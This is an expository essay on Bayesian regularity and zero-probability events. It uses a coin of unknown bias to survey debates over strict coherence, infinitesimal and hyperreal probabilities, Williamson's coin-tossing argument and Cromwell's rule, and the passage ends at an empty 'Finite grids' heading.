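Giving away a ticket on θ = 0.5 looks like a bad deal, even if it can't lead to a certain loss, because the seller loses $1 if the coin is perfectly fair and gains nothing if it isn't. In 1955, Abner Shimony and Kemeny proposed that rational credences should rule out such bets too. Rudolf Carnap called this requirement strict coherence. Tang's *Regularity Reformulated* defines it as having credences that do not lead to any set of bets that loses money in at least one possible outcome and makes money in none.

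A person with a credence of zero in a possible proposition would consider zero a fair price for a bet that pays out if the proposition is true. Selling the bet at that price risks a loss with no chance of a gain, which strict coherence forbids. Strict coherence therefore requires regularity, which means giving every possible proposition a positive probability. No real-valued prior on a continuous parameter θ can satisfy this, because only countably many of θ's uncountably many values can have positive probability.

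Supporters of regularity disagree about what "possible" means. According to Tang, Shimony, Kemeny and Carnap had logical possibility in mind. But to use an example from Hájek's *Staying Regular?*, logic alone doesn't rule out that Clinton is the number 17, and it seems reasonable to give that a credence of zero. David Lewis counted a proposition as possible if it is true in some possible world. That includes the proposition that no thinking being exists, which anyone who has credences can tell is false. If "possible" means compatible with what a person knows, regularity lets people be certain of any ordinary fact they know, such as that no asteroid hit the Earth in 400 BCE. Tang thinks this is too lenient for most supporters of regularity. Easwaran and Hájek both discuss a version in which a proposition is possible for anyone who isn't certain that it is false. These distinctions matter little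 for a coin that nobody has examined, since a bias of exactly 0.5 is possible in all of these senses.

The free-ticket argument assumes that a person regards a bet as fair when its price exactly matches their credence. Easwaran assumes only that it is favourable to buy below that price and to sell above it, and that the credence doesn't settle what to do at the exact price. Someone with a credence of zero in θ = 0.5 should then be happy to sell the ticket for any positive amount, however small, but need not give it away. Giving it away has an expected value of zero, the same as doing nothing. The person can break the tie by noticing that giving the ticket away might lose money and can't make any.

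The ordinary Dutch book argument still works after this change. The person with credences of 0.6 in both heads and tails will find each ticket favourable at 59 cents, and will still lose 18 cents on the pair. Whenever a finite set of bets guarantees a loss, we can improve every price slightly for the bettor and still guarantee a smaller loss. We can't do this with the free ticket, because any positive price gives the seller a chance to make money.

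The usual way to satisfy regularity is to give θ = 0.5 an infinitesimal credence, which is greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. Easwaran points out that a ticket on θ = 0.5 then has no fair price in dollars, because zero is too low and every positive amount is too high. This approach therefore conflicts with the possible objection that every bet must have an exactly fair price.

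A simpler reply is that a possible loss is less serious than a certain one. Easwaran doesn't rely on it, because it would mean that a rational person may risk a loss with no chance of a gain. It's also doubtful that anyone could ever collect on the free ticket, since no finite number of tosses can establish that θ is exactly 0.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Frank Ramsey and de Finetti both wanted to tie credences to bets that people could actually settle.

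### Learning and stubbornness

Lewis and Brian Skyrms each defended regularity in 1980 with arguments about learning. One argument assumes that a rational person should be able to learn any possible proposition. On learning B, the person replaces each credence P(A) with P(A | B), but the ratio formula leaves P(A | B) undefined if P(B) is zero. To avoid being left with no credences, the person must give every possible B a positive probability.

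Easwaran replies that there are other accounts of conditional probability besides the ratio formula. Kolmogorov's, Popper's and Rényi's all allow conditioning on events with probability zero, and none requires regularity.

Pruss (2021), in *On two arguments for Bayesian regularity*, adds that the argument applies only to propositions that could be somebody's evidence. A person's evidence might be that a multimeter seems to show 3.1 volts, but no one could simply observe that all of relativity theory is true. Likewise, no one could simply observe the exact bias of a coin. People observe finite sequences of tosses, and every such sequence has positive probability under the flat prior.

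Lewis also argued that a person with zero credence in a possible proposition "would stubbornly refuse to believe" it whatever the evidence. A and B together can't be more probable than A alone, so if P(A) is zero and P(B) is positive, the ratio formula makes P(A | B) zero too. A person who starts with the flat prior will therefore never have a positive credence that the coin is exactly fair, however many tosses they see.

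Easwaran answers this with a dilemma. If people can learn null propositions (those with probability zero), then learning one can raise the probability of another above zero. For example, the statement that θ is either 0.5 or 0.7 has probability zero under the flat prior, but someone who learned it from a reliable informant could then have a high credence in θ = 0.5. If people can't learn null propositions, they can never get evidence that would justify a high credence in θ = 0.5, and it is reasonable to keep its probability at zero.

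The second half of this reply is convincing for the coin tosses. After a million tosses, exactly half of them heads, the data are only about 1.00000002 times as probable if θ is 0.5 as if θ is 0.5000001. Someone who declines to single out 0.5 on this evidence isn't ignoring anything in the data.

Giving θ = 0.5 an infinitesimal probability instead of zero wouldn't make it easier for evidence to change people's minds either. Let A be the hypothesis that θ is exactly 0.5, and let B be the evidence. The product of P(A | B) and P(B) can't be greater than P(A), so if P(A) is infinitesimal and P(B) is an ordinary positive number, P(A | B) must be smaller than every ordinary positive number. Easwaran concludes that supporters of infinitesimals, like their opponents, have to accept that only evidence whose own probability was zero or infinitesimal could make them believe A.

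The dilemma does not, however, excuse a prior that excludes a whole range of values. If someone's prior is flat from 0.4 to 0.6 and the coin lands heads 700 times in 1,000 tosses, the prior gives that result a positive probability, so the result can be evidence. The data are more than two billion times as probable under a bias of 0.7 as under any value the prior allows. Yet the person's credence that θ is above 0.6 remains zero, so Lewis's complaint is fair here.

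### Ranking possible events above contradictions

People are surely more confident that θ is exactly 0.5 than that θ is both below 0.3 and above 0.6. If greater confidence always means higher credence, and contradictions have credence zero, then θ = 0.5 must have credence above zero. Easwaran suspects that this reasoning motivates most supporters of regularity, although they rarely spell it out.

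Easwaran rejects the assumption that a single number captures everything about a person's confidence. A Bayesian description of the person also includes the set of possibilities that they haven't ruled out and their conditional credences, and we can use either of these to rank two propositions with probability zero:

- **Conditional credence.** A ranks above B if A is more probable than B, given that at least one of them is true. If A is θ = 0.5 and B is a contradiction, then "at least one is true" just means that θ is 0.5. Given this, A has probability 1 and B has probability 0.
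- **Set inclusion.** A ranks above B if A has a higher probability, or if A is true in every possibility where B is true and in some others as well. A contradiction is true in no possibility, so every possible proposition ranks above it. By the same rule, "θ is 0.5 or 0.7" ranks above "θ is 0.5".

Thong (2023) shows in *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity* that neither method always gives the right ranking. The counterexample, translated to the coin, compares the range of biases from 0.8 to 0.9, including both endpoints, with the range from 0.1 up to but not including 0.2.

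A person with a flat prior should be equally confident in any two ranges of the same length that include their endpoints, such as 0.1 to 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.9. If they should also be more confident in every possible value than in a contradiction, then removing 0.2 from the first range must lower their confidence in it, if only slightly. They should then be less confident in the first range without 0.2 than in the range from 0.8 to 0.9.

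Neither of Easwaran's methods gives this result. Both ranges have probability 0.1, because the missing endpoint has probability zero, so each has probability 0.5 given that θ is in one of them. Neither range contains the other. A related method from de Finetti compares the two propositions given that exactly one is true, and it fails in the same way.

Thong doesn't regard this argument as conclusive, since somebody may find a better method. Using the methods in only one direction would also avoid the problem. If A is more probable than B given that at least one is true, then A ranks higher, but if the two are equally probable, their ranking stays open. This is enough to rank θ = 0.5 above a contradiction. Thong nevertheless concludes that Easwaran's reply to the argument for regularity fails. That seems too strong, because the reply requires only one case in which confidence differs while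 the credences are equal, and the one-way version provides one.

Thong (2025), in *Not staying regular?*, uses a lottery with a ticket for every natural number to prove that four claims can't all be true: rational credences are real numbers; credences and set relations together determine how a person ranks events; an event with a higher conditional credence ranks higher; and two particular rankings of the events in the lottery are each rational for someone. Someone who wants to keep real-valued credences may therefore have to accept that those credences don't give a complete ranking of events.

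Not everyone agrees that these comparisons need explaining. Thong lists Timothy Williamson, Alexander Pruss and Matthew Parker among the philosophers who deny that a rational person must be more confident in every possible event than in an impossible one.

### Null events in a long run of trials

In a two-page section of his 1933 book, the *Grundbegriffe*, on applying probability to the world, Kolmogorov wrote that an impossible event must have probability zero, but an event with probability zero need not be impossible. He followed this with a stronger claim, which Vovk (2026) examines in *The non-mathematical section of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*. The claim is that if an event has probability zero, we can be practically certain it won't happen in one particular trial, but it might still happen in a long enough series. It might happen once in n trials, for example, which would give it a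 frequency of 1/n.

To apply this to the coin, suppose a machine bends one coin after another, with a flat distribution of biases. If we name an exact bias before it starts, say 0.7, each coin has probability zero of matching it. For any fixed number of coins, the probability that at least one matches is at most a sum of zeros, whether or not the coins are independent. Countable additivity extends this to an endless run, so the probability that the machine ever produces a match is still zero, which contradicts the stronger claim.

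Vovk finds that the claim is consistent with Kolmogorov's first five axioms, which require only finite additivity. Some finitely additive probabilities give each coin probability zero of matching but make it certain that some coin eventually will. The position of the first match is then like the winning number in de Finetti's lottery, where each number has probability zero but one of them is sure to come up. The coins can be independent, and every prediction about a fixed number of them is the same as if no match would ever occur. Finite additivity allows such probabilities but does not require them, and nobody can write one out explicitly, because the proof that they exist relies on the axiom of choice or something similar.

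Kolmogorov introduced countable additivity later in the book, as a sixth axiom. The 1974 Russian edition toned down the stronger claim and dropped the example of 1/n. The simpler remark, that probability zero does not imply impossibility, holds with or without the sixth axiom. A coin with a bias of exactly 0.7 is not a contradiction, even if the machine has probability zero of ever producing one.

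### Hájek's case against strict coherence

In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek lists many supporters of regularity, from Kemeny and Shimony in 1955 to Vieri Benci and colleagues in 2013, and says that he disagrees with them. In *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?*, he rejects each defence of regularity as a norm of rationality and argues that regularity conflicts with the Bayesian theory of rational action.

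In *Staying Regular?*, Hájek starts his argument with a dart thrown at random at the numbers from 0 to 1. The dart could land on any point, but if probabilities are real numbers, almost every point must have probability zero. He argues that enlarging the number system only postpones the problem, because the set of possibilities can always be enlarged too.

Some sets of landing points, known as non-measurable sets, have no probability at all, because they are too irregular for the uniform distribution to give them a consistent length. The dart could still land in such a set, and making zero probabilities slightly larger wouldn't give the set a probability. In his 2003 paper, Hájek had proved a more general result, which he called the Four Horn theorem, that every assignment of probabilities leaves uncountably many genuine possibilities with a probability that is zero, infinitesimal, vague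 or undefined.

But Hájek thinks the zeros cause problems. Under the standard definition, two events are independent if the probability of both is the product of their separate probabilities. An event with probability zero is therefore independent of itself, since 0 = 0 × 0. This makes the dart's landing on 1/2 independent of itself, even though learning that it landed there settles whether it did.

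Hájek also describes a choice between an offer of $1 million if the dart lands exactly on 1/2 and an offer of nothing. Both have an expected value of zero. Hájek prefers the first because it can't turn out worse and might turn out far better, and he considers this a counterexample to the usual interpretation of expected utility theory. This is the free ticket case from the buyer's side, and Easwaran's tie-breaker also ranks the first offer higher.

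Hájek concludes that Bayesians should continue to give some possible values probability zero and should revise their theory to accommodate this. He recommends starting from conditional probabilities, using them to redefine independence and updating, and revising decision theory to handle choices like this one. Someone estimating the bias of a coin can mostly do without these revisions, because data and practical decisions depend on events with positive probability.

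### Cromwell's rule and log-odds

Statisticians have a less formal version of regularity, which is to avoid prior probabilities of 0 and 1 except for statements that are logically false or true. Dennis Lindley named it Cromwell's rule, after a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell asked the General Assembly of the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley suggested leaving a little probability, perhaps one in a million, for the Moon being made of green cheese. With a prior of zero, even astronauts returning with samples of the cheese would not change your mind.

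Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, went further in *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*. He based his argument on log-odds, a different scale for measuring uncertainty. The odds of a proposition are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9. The log-odds in decibels are 10 times the base-10 logarithm of the odds. On this scale, updating on evidence is addition. For example, a probability of 0.0001 is about −40 decibels. Evidence that is 100 times as likely if the proposition is true as if it is false adds 20 decibels, giving −20, or a probability of about 0.01.

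The distance between two points on the scale is the amount of evidence needed to move between them. Probabilities of 0.502 and 0.503 are about 0.02 decibels apart, while 0.9999 and 0.99999 are 10 decibels apart. A probability of 1 lies at plus infinity and 0 at minus infinity, so only infinitely strong evidence could move anyone to either. Yudkowsky proposes that 0 and 1 should not count as probabilities, just as plus and minus infinity do not count as real numbers. He admits that this would mean rederiving theorems that rely on the probabilities of all possibilities summing to 1. But he doubts that anyone can list all the possibilities for a real die, which might land on its edge or be hit by a meteor.

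The decibel scale shows how a very small probability differs from zero. Suppose a coin's bias can only be 0.5 or 0.7. Every ten tosses with seven heads add about 3.6 decibels to the log-odds of 0.7. Someone who starts with a credence of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ in 0.7 is at −1,000 decibels and will reach even odds after about 2,800 tosses at this rate, but no number of tosses will raise a credence that starts at zero.

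Readers of Yudkowsky's essay quickly raised the problem of continuous distributions. One commenter asked for the probability that a random number between 0 and 1 is rational. He or she noted that any distribution over this interval must assign probability zero to some sets of numbers, and saw no way around this except to stop talking about uncountable sets. Another commenter replied that the probability is zero, that this is fine, and that the mistake is to think that events with probability zero are impossible.

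This objection succeeds against a ban on all zeros. The log-odds argument shows that finite evidence cannot reduce a positive probability to zero, but the flat prior's zeros don't come from evidence. They come from shrinking intervals to single points. Under the flat prior, the interval from 0.69 to 0.71 starts at about −17 decibels. It rises to −12 after seven heads in ten tosses and to just above 0 after 700 heads in 1,000. Making a very narrow interval ten times narrower lowers its log-odds by about 10 decibels, and the exact value 0.7 is at minus infinity only because it is the limit of ever narrower intervals.

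### No interval of possible values

For a continuous parameter, a weaker form of Cromwell's rule still applies. No interval around a possible value should get probability zero, which means the prior's support should contain every value that might be true. The flat prior and Beta(2,2) both satisfy this rule. A prior that gives zero probability to all biases above 0.6 breaks it, unless something rules those biases out.

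Unlike regularity, this rule is easy to follow with real-valued probabilities. There are uncountably many exact values, but any collection of non-overlapping intervals is countable, because each interval contains a different fraction and the fractions can be listed. Any density that is positive everywhere between 0 and 1 gives every interval in that range a positive probability.

A prior that breaks the rule can still be coherent in de Finetti's sense. The prior that is flat from 0.4 to 0.6 obeys the axioms, so no finite set of bets at its prices is sure to lose. But if θ is outside that range, no results from tossing the coin can correct the prior.

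A positive probability may not be enough for learning either. Pruss argues that if we want to confirm a theory such as relativity, we presumably want to do so before the heat death of the universe, and perhaps within a human lifetime. Human beings can distinguish only finitely many observations, and each one takes time, so if the prior probability of relativity were low enough, nobody could gather the evidence in time. A credence of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ can recover after a few thousand coin tosses, but Pruss regards it as too low for relativity theory. Wanting to keep an open mind is therefore a reason to limit how small some priors may be, and regularity doesn't set such a limit.

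In *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems* (2021), Pruss argues that the cases philosophers discuss most, such as endless sequences of tosses and continuous spinners, don't come up in scientific practice. For the zero-probability cases that do, he proposes using ordinary real-valued probabilities and choosing a distribution that preserves "enough" regularity for the problem at hand.

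## Attempts to give every possible value a positive probability

Hájek's proof that nearly every value of θ must get probability zero assumes that probabilities are real numbers and that θ can be any number in a continuum. Supporters of regularity have mostly given up the first assumption and allowed infinitesimal probabilities. One can also keep real-valued probabilities and weaken the goal, either by requiring positive probabilities only for events that somebody could describe or by replacing the continuum with a finite grid.

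### Infinitesimals and the hyperreal numbers

Leibniz used infinitesimals in his calculus in the seventeenth century, but most mathematicians long thought the idea was inconsistent. Abraham Robinson made infinitesimals rigorous in the 1960s with the hyperreal numbers, as Wenmackers recounts in *Infinitesimal Probabilities*.

One way to build the hyperreals is to treat each infinite sequence of real numbers as a single number. The sequence 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, … stands for the ordinary number 0.7. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, … stands for an infinitesimal, because it eventually falls below any positive real number and stays there. Arithmetic works position by position, so dividing 1 by this infinitesimal gives the infinite number 1, 2, 3, …. The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … must equal either 0 or 1, but the sequence alone doesn't determine which. An ultrafilter settles all such cases by counting, for every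 set of positions, either that set or the remaining positions as decisive. It never counts a finite set as decisive. The resulting numbers obey the same rules of algebra as the reals, and each finite hyperreal is infinitely close to exactly one real number.

In 1969, Allen Bernstein and Frank Wattenberg used hyperreals to measure the chance that an infinitely fine dart, thrown at the interval from 0 to 1, hits a given point. The same method works for the coin. It uses an infinite hyperreal whole number N and a set of N points that includes every real number from 0 to 1. Building such a set requires a larger version of the construction with sequences. The set is hyperfinite, meaning it follows the rules for finite sets although it has infinitely many members. If each point has probability 1/N, the total is N × 1/N = 1. The probability of an interval is the number of points in it divided by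 N, and with a suitable set of points this differs from the interval's length by at most an infinitesimal.

The points can't be evenly spaced at 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on, because that grid would miss every irrational bias. The square root of 1/2, for example, is not a ratio of whole numbers, and since the hyperreals obey the same rules, it's not a ratio of infinite whole numbers either.

With this prior, Bayes' theorem applies directly to exact values. After seven heads in ten tosses, the probability that θ is exactly 0.7 is 1/N × 0.267 ÷ (1/11), or about 2.9/N. The data have multiplied the probability of that point by about 2.9, which is the posterior density at 0.7 under the ordinary flat prior. The ratio formula also works for evidence that had probability zero under the flat prior. If an informant then says that θ is either 0.5 or 0.7, the probability of 0.7 becomes 2.9/(2.9 + 1.3), or about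 0.69.

### The axioms of non-Archimedean probability

A number system is non-Archimedean if it contains infinitesimals other than zero. Edward Nelson published the first axioms for probabilities in such a system in 1987, but his sets of outcomes were also hyperfinite, so the theory didn't apply directly to ordinary infinite sets. Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers (2011), in *Non-Archimedean Probability*, wanted one that did. Their main example is de Finetti's fair lottery with a ticket for every whole number. They wanted every ticket to have the same positive probability, every set of tickets to have some probability, and the probability of a set to come from summing over its tickets. They adopt five axioms:

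1. Every set of outcomes has a probability, which belongs to a number system that includes the reals.
2. No probability is negative.
3. A set has probability 1 if and only if it contains every outcome.
4. The probabilities of two sets with no outcome in common add up.
5. Given any non-empty finite set of outcomes, every conditional probability is a real number, and these conditional probabilities determine the probability of every set through a generalised limit.

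Regularity follows from the third axiom. If a set has probability zero, the outcomes outside it have probability 1, so by that axiom they include every outcome and the set is empty. Each ticket in the fair lottery therefore has a positive probability, which must be infinitesimal because de Finetti's argument rules out anything larger.

The last axiom replaces countable additivity and recovers probabilities from conditional ones by taking a generalised limit over finite sets of outcomes. In the fair lottery, the probability that an even ticket wins, given that the winner is in a particular finite set, is the proportion of even tickets in that set. Benci and colleagues show that Kolmogorov's theory also recovers probabilities from conditional ones, but with an ordinary limit over a growing sequence of events. Their own limit covers all finite sets of outcomes together, preserves sums and products,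 and can be infinitesimal. For example, each ticket in a fair lottery with n tickets has a 1/n chance of winning. The ordinary limit as n grows is zero, but the generalised limit is a positive infinitesimal.

Giving every exact bias of the coin the same probability doesn't guarantee that an interval's probability matches its length. A finite set of biases can have two-thirds of its members below 0.5, and the axioms allow the generalised limit to favour such sets. The modeller has to choose a limit that makes the probabilities of intervals match their lengths.

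The axioms also exclude some reasonable priors. Benci and colleagues prove that the ratio of any two outcomes' probabilities is a real number. Suppose someone gives θ = 0.5 a credence of 1/2 and spreads the rest evenly over the other biases. Each other bias then has an infinitesimal probability, so its ratio to 1/2 is also infinitesimal, which the last axiom rules out. A model whose outcomes are exact biases therefore can't represent these credences, although an ordinary real-valued prior can.

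A problem like the loss of countable additivity arises even without unfamiliar numbers. DiBella (2022), in *Fair Infinite Lotteries, Qualitative Probability, and Regularity*, uses no numerical probabilities and considers only which events are at least as probable as others. A natural counterpart of countable additivity in this setting is monotone continuity, which says that if B is at least as probable as every event in a growing sequence, it is also at least as probable as the event that at least one of them occurs. DiBella proves that this fails for a uniform distribution if single points are equally probable and no impossible event is at least as probable as a possible one.

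For the coin, let B be the biases above 0 and below 0.5, and let the sequence be the biases from 0 up to 0.4, from 0 up to 0.49, from 0 up to 0.499 and so on. B lacks the value 0 but has extra values near 0.5, so under a flat prior it is at least as probable as every event in the sequence. Together, the events in the sequence cover every bias in B plus the value 0. If 0 ranks above a contradiction, B is less probable than this combined event. A person who wants a flat prior must therefore choose between ranking every possible value above a contradiction and keeping this kind of continuity.

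### An endless run of heads

In 2007, Timothy Williamson argued that infinitesimals can't save regularity. He imagined a fair coin tossed once a second forever. Let p be the probability that every toss lands heads, and q the probability that every toss after the first lands heads.

1. The tosses are independent, so p is the probability of heads on the first toss times q, or q/2.
2. The two runs of heads are alike in every physical respect, except that one starts a second later, so p = q.
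3. Therefore p = p/2, and the only solution is p = 0.

The algebra works for hyperreal numbers as well as real ones. An endless run of heads is possible, so regularity fails.

Most of the debate is about the second step. Colin Howson objected in 2017 that the events aren't alike. In the usual model, only one sequence of results has heads on every toss, while two have heads on every toss after the first, because the first can land either way. Parker (2018), in *Symmetry arguments against regular probability*, replies that Williamson was comparing physical events, not the sets that represent them. He defends the step on the premises that the laws of physics are the same at all times and places, and that the chance of an event depends only on these laws and the local circumstances. A supporter of regularity has to reject one of these premises. Because rational credences normally follow known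 chances, the argument extends to credences. *A Better Way of Framing Williamson’s Coin-Tossing Argument* (2019) drops the claim that the events are alike and restates the argument using shifts in the standard mathematical model of repeated tosses, but concludes that it still fails.

In *Infinitesimal Probabilities*, Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers (2018) argue that arguments of this kind confuse different models. They illustrate this with an argument they reject, about a fair infinite lottery in which each ticket in the urn has probability p. On this argument, removing one ticket should raise the probability of each of the others to p/(1 − p), but the urn looks the same as before, so the probability should still be p. The two values are equal only if p is zero. Parker answers that Williamson compares two events within one model. Parker also doubts the urn calculation, since a supporter of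 regularity has no general rule that removing a ticket changes the probability of any particular remaining ticket.

Bottazzi and Katz (2025), in *History of Archimedean and Non-Archimedean Approaches to Uniform Processes*, argue that the critics build their preferred model into the example. In their view, we need to model a vast number of tosses. Describing the tosses as happening "once a second forever" already numbers them 1, 2, 3 and so on, and only with such a numbering can someone drop the first toss and have a run of the same kind left. We could instead represent the vast number by an infinite hyperreal N. All heads then has probability 1/2ᴺ, and heads on every toss after the first has probability 1/2ᴺ⁻¹, twice as much. These probabilities don't conflict, because N − 1 tosses are fewer than N.

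This is a good reply if infinity just stands in for a very large number. It doesn't answer Williamson's case, which has a first toss, a next toss after every toss, and no others. Bottazzi and Katz point out that nobody knows whether infinite sequences physically exist. But regularity, as Shimony, Kemeny and Carnap understood it, applies to everything that is logically possible, and an endless series of tosses seems logically possible. Bottazzi and Katz would need to reject one of Parker's premises or limit regularity to a narrower class of events. None of this affects someone estimating a coin's bias from a finite number of tosses.

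### Rotating a spinner

A second argument from symmetry uses only one random event. Suppose a machine spins a pointer on a circular dial marked from 0 to 1, then bends the coin so that its bias equals the number where the pointer stops. If the spinner is fair, rotating a set of positions around the dial shouldn't change the set's probability.

An infinite sequence of marks runs around a dial, starting at 0, with each mark one radian past the last. A radian is about 0.159 of a full turn, so the marks are at about 0, 0.159, 0.318 and so on, wrapping around after 1. No two marks coincide, because a radian is an irrational fraction of a turn. Rotating the set by one radian moves each mark to the next, which gives the same set without the point at 0. If the rotation leaves the probability unchanged, the set has the same probability with or without that point, so the point must have probability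 zero.

*More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* shows that the problem also arises for sets that don't overlap. This addresses a reply that a defender of regularity could make, that the rotated set should be less probable because it is only part of the original. One group contains the first, third, fifth and so on of the marks, and the other contains the second, fourth, sixth and so on. Rotating the first group by one radian gives the second group, and rotating the second by one radian gives the first group without 0. Neither rotation maps a set onto part of itself, but if both preserve probability, then 0 again has probability zero.

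Parker accepts that real dart throws aren't perfectly symmetrical and that no standard physical principle guarantees a perfectly symmetrical spinner. A defender of regularity can say that every real spinner departs from symmetry by an infinitesimal amount, which no observed frequencies could refute. Parker objects that regularity would make a perfectly fair spinner impossible, which is a strong conclusion to draw from an argument about betting or open-mindedness.

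Bottazzi and Katz agree that no hyperfinite model is symmetrical under every real rotation. Only rotations by a rational fraction of a turn can map a finite set of points on a circle onto itself, and a hyperfinite set behaves like a finite one. But Bottazzi and Katz deny that a fair spinner needs full symmetry. They show that one regular model is symmetrical under every rotation by a rational fraction of a turn, and that another gives exactly equal probabilities to intervals of equal length, if each interval includes its left endpoint but not its right. The asymmetries concern sets that the ordinary flat prior gives probability zero, like the marks on the dial, or sets that differ from each other by such a set.

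This may be enough for the coin, because there is rarely a physical reason to rotate biases around a circle. The second version also handles the comparison that Thong used against Easwaran. It makes the biases from 0.8 to 0.9, including both endpoints, more probable than those from 0.1 up to but not including 0.2, by the infinitesimal probability of a single point.

### Choosing an infinitesimal

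Pruss (2018) proves in *Underdetermination of infinitesimal probabilities* that the choice of which infinitesimal probability to give θ = 0.5 is arbitrary. Hájek and Easwaran had suspected that nobody could say which one was right, because the usual constructions of the hyperreals rely on the axiom of choice and don't pick out a particular system. Pruss shows that this reason is mistaken, since mathematicians can specify a particular hyperreal system, but the choice of probabilities is still arbitrary.

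The proof splits every probability into a real part and an infinitesimal part, and multiplies the infinitesimal part by any positive real number, such as 2. Suppose θ = 0.5 has probability ε, the biases from 0 up to and including 0.5 have probability 0.5 + ε, and the remaining biases have probability 0.5 − ε. After doubling, these become 2ε, 0.5 + 2ε and 0.5 − 2ε, and the last two still add up to 1. The new probabilities are still finitely additive and regular. They rank all events in the same order as the original probabilities, and they give the same ranking by expected value of any two bets with real-valued stakes. A person's judgements and choices between such bets therefore cannot provide a reason to prefer ε to 2ε.

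In *Internality, transfer, and infinitesimal modeling of infinite processes*, Bottazzi and Katz reply that the doubled probabilities don't belong to the theory, because the rules of the real numbers carry over only to what the theory calls internal objects, and the doubled function isn't one of them. In the hyperfinite model of the coin, each of N points has probability 1/N, so the probabilities add up to 1. Doubling them would make the sum 2, even though the whole range still has probability 1. For a given set of N points, 1/N is the only uniform probability that makes the sum 1.

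But someone still has to choose the set. Kremer (2014), in *Indeterminacy of fair infinite lotteries*, discusses a similar choice in an earlier theory by Wenmackers and Leon Horsten, where each ultrafilter gives different probabilities for the lottery on the whole numbers. The differences are only infinitesimal, but they can affect how outcomes rank by probability. Among the first n tickets, there are as many odd tickets as even ones if n is even, and one more odd ticket if n is odd. An ultrafilter that follows the even cases makes odd and even winners equally probable, while one that follows the odd cases makes an odd winner slightly more probable.

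Bottazzi and Katz answer that real-valued models aren't unique either. The usual flat distribution leaves some very irregular sets without a probability. If we accept the axiom of choice, there are many ways to extend it to more of these sets while keeping all the rotational symmetry, and nothing about a spinner determines which extension is right. This is a fair objection to the claim that physical intuition determines a single model. But the ordinary extensions differ only on sets that are hard even to define, and statisticians don't need to choose one. Hyperreal models were meant to supply the probability that the coin is perfectly fair, and they can differ on that number.

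Easwaran objects more generally that hyperreals make distinctions that don't exist among anyone's credences in ordinary propositions. One premise of his argument is that real numbers can describe all physical quantities, presumably including whatever in a person fixes their credences. Parker likewise complains of "excess structure". Bottazzi and Katz respond that in some versions of the theory, including Nelson's, infinitesimals aren't additional numbers. These versions keep the ordinary axioms for the real line and add the word "standard" to the language of mathematics, with rules for its use. An infinitesimal is then a real number that is smaller in size than every standard positive real number. This answers the charge of inflating the number system, but Easwaran's objection remains for credences, because the response doesn't explain what would make one person's credence ε and another's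 2ε.

### Running out of numbers

The cardinality argument is that for any fixed number system, even one with infinitesimals, some set of possibilities is too large for every member to have a positive probability. As a finite example, suppose probabilities can only be multiples of 0.001 and there are 1,001 outcomes. If every outcome has a positive probability, the total probability rises each time another outcome is added. The running total must therefore take 1,001 different positive values, but only 1,000 are available.

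Hofweber's *Cardinality Arguments Against Regular Probability Measures* sets out Pruss's version for the hyperreals. For any hyperreal system, there is a set with more outcomes than the system has numbers. The axiom of choice lets us order these outcomes so that every non-empty collection of them has a first member. Each outcome then has a set of outcomes that come before it. Each later set contains every earlier one plus at least one more outcome, so regularity requires it to have a higher probability. This would take more probabilities than the system has numbers. The argument supports Hájek's point that a larger number system only postpones the problem.

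Hofweber accepts the mathematics but rejects the assumption that one number system must measure every probability. He compares this with counting, where the natural numbers measure the size of every finite collection but infinite collections need other numbers. He argues that we should likewise look at the possibilities first and then choose a large enough hyperreal system. A suitable system always exists. For any real-valued probability function, including the coin's flat prior, there is a regular hyperreal one that differs from it by at most an infinitesimal wherever the original is defined.

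Hájek had objected that a theory with such freedom in choosing its number system would look very different from Kolmogorov's. In Hofweber's version, probability is still a function on a collection of events, but its values lie in a number system chosen to suit that collection, and it need only be finitely additive. This answers the cardinality argument, but a person who begins to consider a much larger set of possibilities may have to change the scale they use to measure credences, and each new scale raises the question of which infinitesimals to use again.

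### A countable list of events

We can avoid infinitesimals by asking for less. A language with a finite alphabet has only countably many sentences, so people can describe only countably many events. Pruss (2019), in *Regularity*, suggests that Bayesians need positive probabilities only for these. With some care about very rich languages, the describable events form a field, which means that if A and B are in the collection, so are "not A" and "A or B". For any countable field, he proves that some countably additive, real-valued probability is positive for every event that isn't empty:

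1. List the non-empty events.
2. Assign them positive weights that add up to 1, such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.
3. Choose one outcome from each event, and give it that event's weight. If the same outcome is chosen more than once, add the weights.
4. The probability of any set is the total weight of the chosen outcomes in it.

Each listed event has positive probability because it contains the outcome we chose for it, which has positive weight. If the list for the coin began with "θ is below 0.5", "θ is exactly 0.7" and "θ is irrational", we might choose 0.2, 0.7 and the square root of 1/2, and give them weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8.

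This prior is unreasonable on its own, because it puts half of the person's credence on a bias of exactly 0.2 for no reason. But mixing even a small share of it into a sensible prior gives every event on the list a positive probability.

For example, someone might put 99% of their credence on the flat density and divide the other 1% among the fractions from 0 to 1. Half of that 1% could go to fractions with denominator 1 in lowest terms (0 and 1), a quarter to denominator 2, an eighth to denominator 3 and so on, split equally among fractions with the same denominator. Then θ = 1/2 has probability 0.0025. The portion for denominator 10 is split among 1/10, 3/10, 7/10 and 9/10, so 7/10 has a probability of about 2.4 in a million. The interval from 0.69 to 0.71 still has a probability of about 0.02.

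Under this prior, unlike the flat one, data can make it probable that θ is exactly 0.7, though slowly. After 70,000 heads in 100,000 tosses, the probability of that value is about 0.0007. If the proportion stayed at exactly 0.7, the value would reach even odds after around 220 billion tosses. Someone with a particular reason to take an exact value seriously would give it a prior probability much higher than a few millionths.

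With masses only on the fractions, every irrational value still has probability zero, and the person is 99% sure that θ is one of those values. We could add masses for the square root of 1/2, π/4 and every other irrational number that somebody can describe, but uncountably many would still have probability zero. Pruss's suggestion is reasonable if regularity is meant to avoid giving away free tickets, since nobody can write a ticket on a number that nobody can describe. It won't satisfy someone who thinks that every possible value, describable or not, deserves more credence than a contradiction.

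### Finite grids

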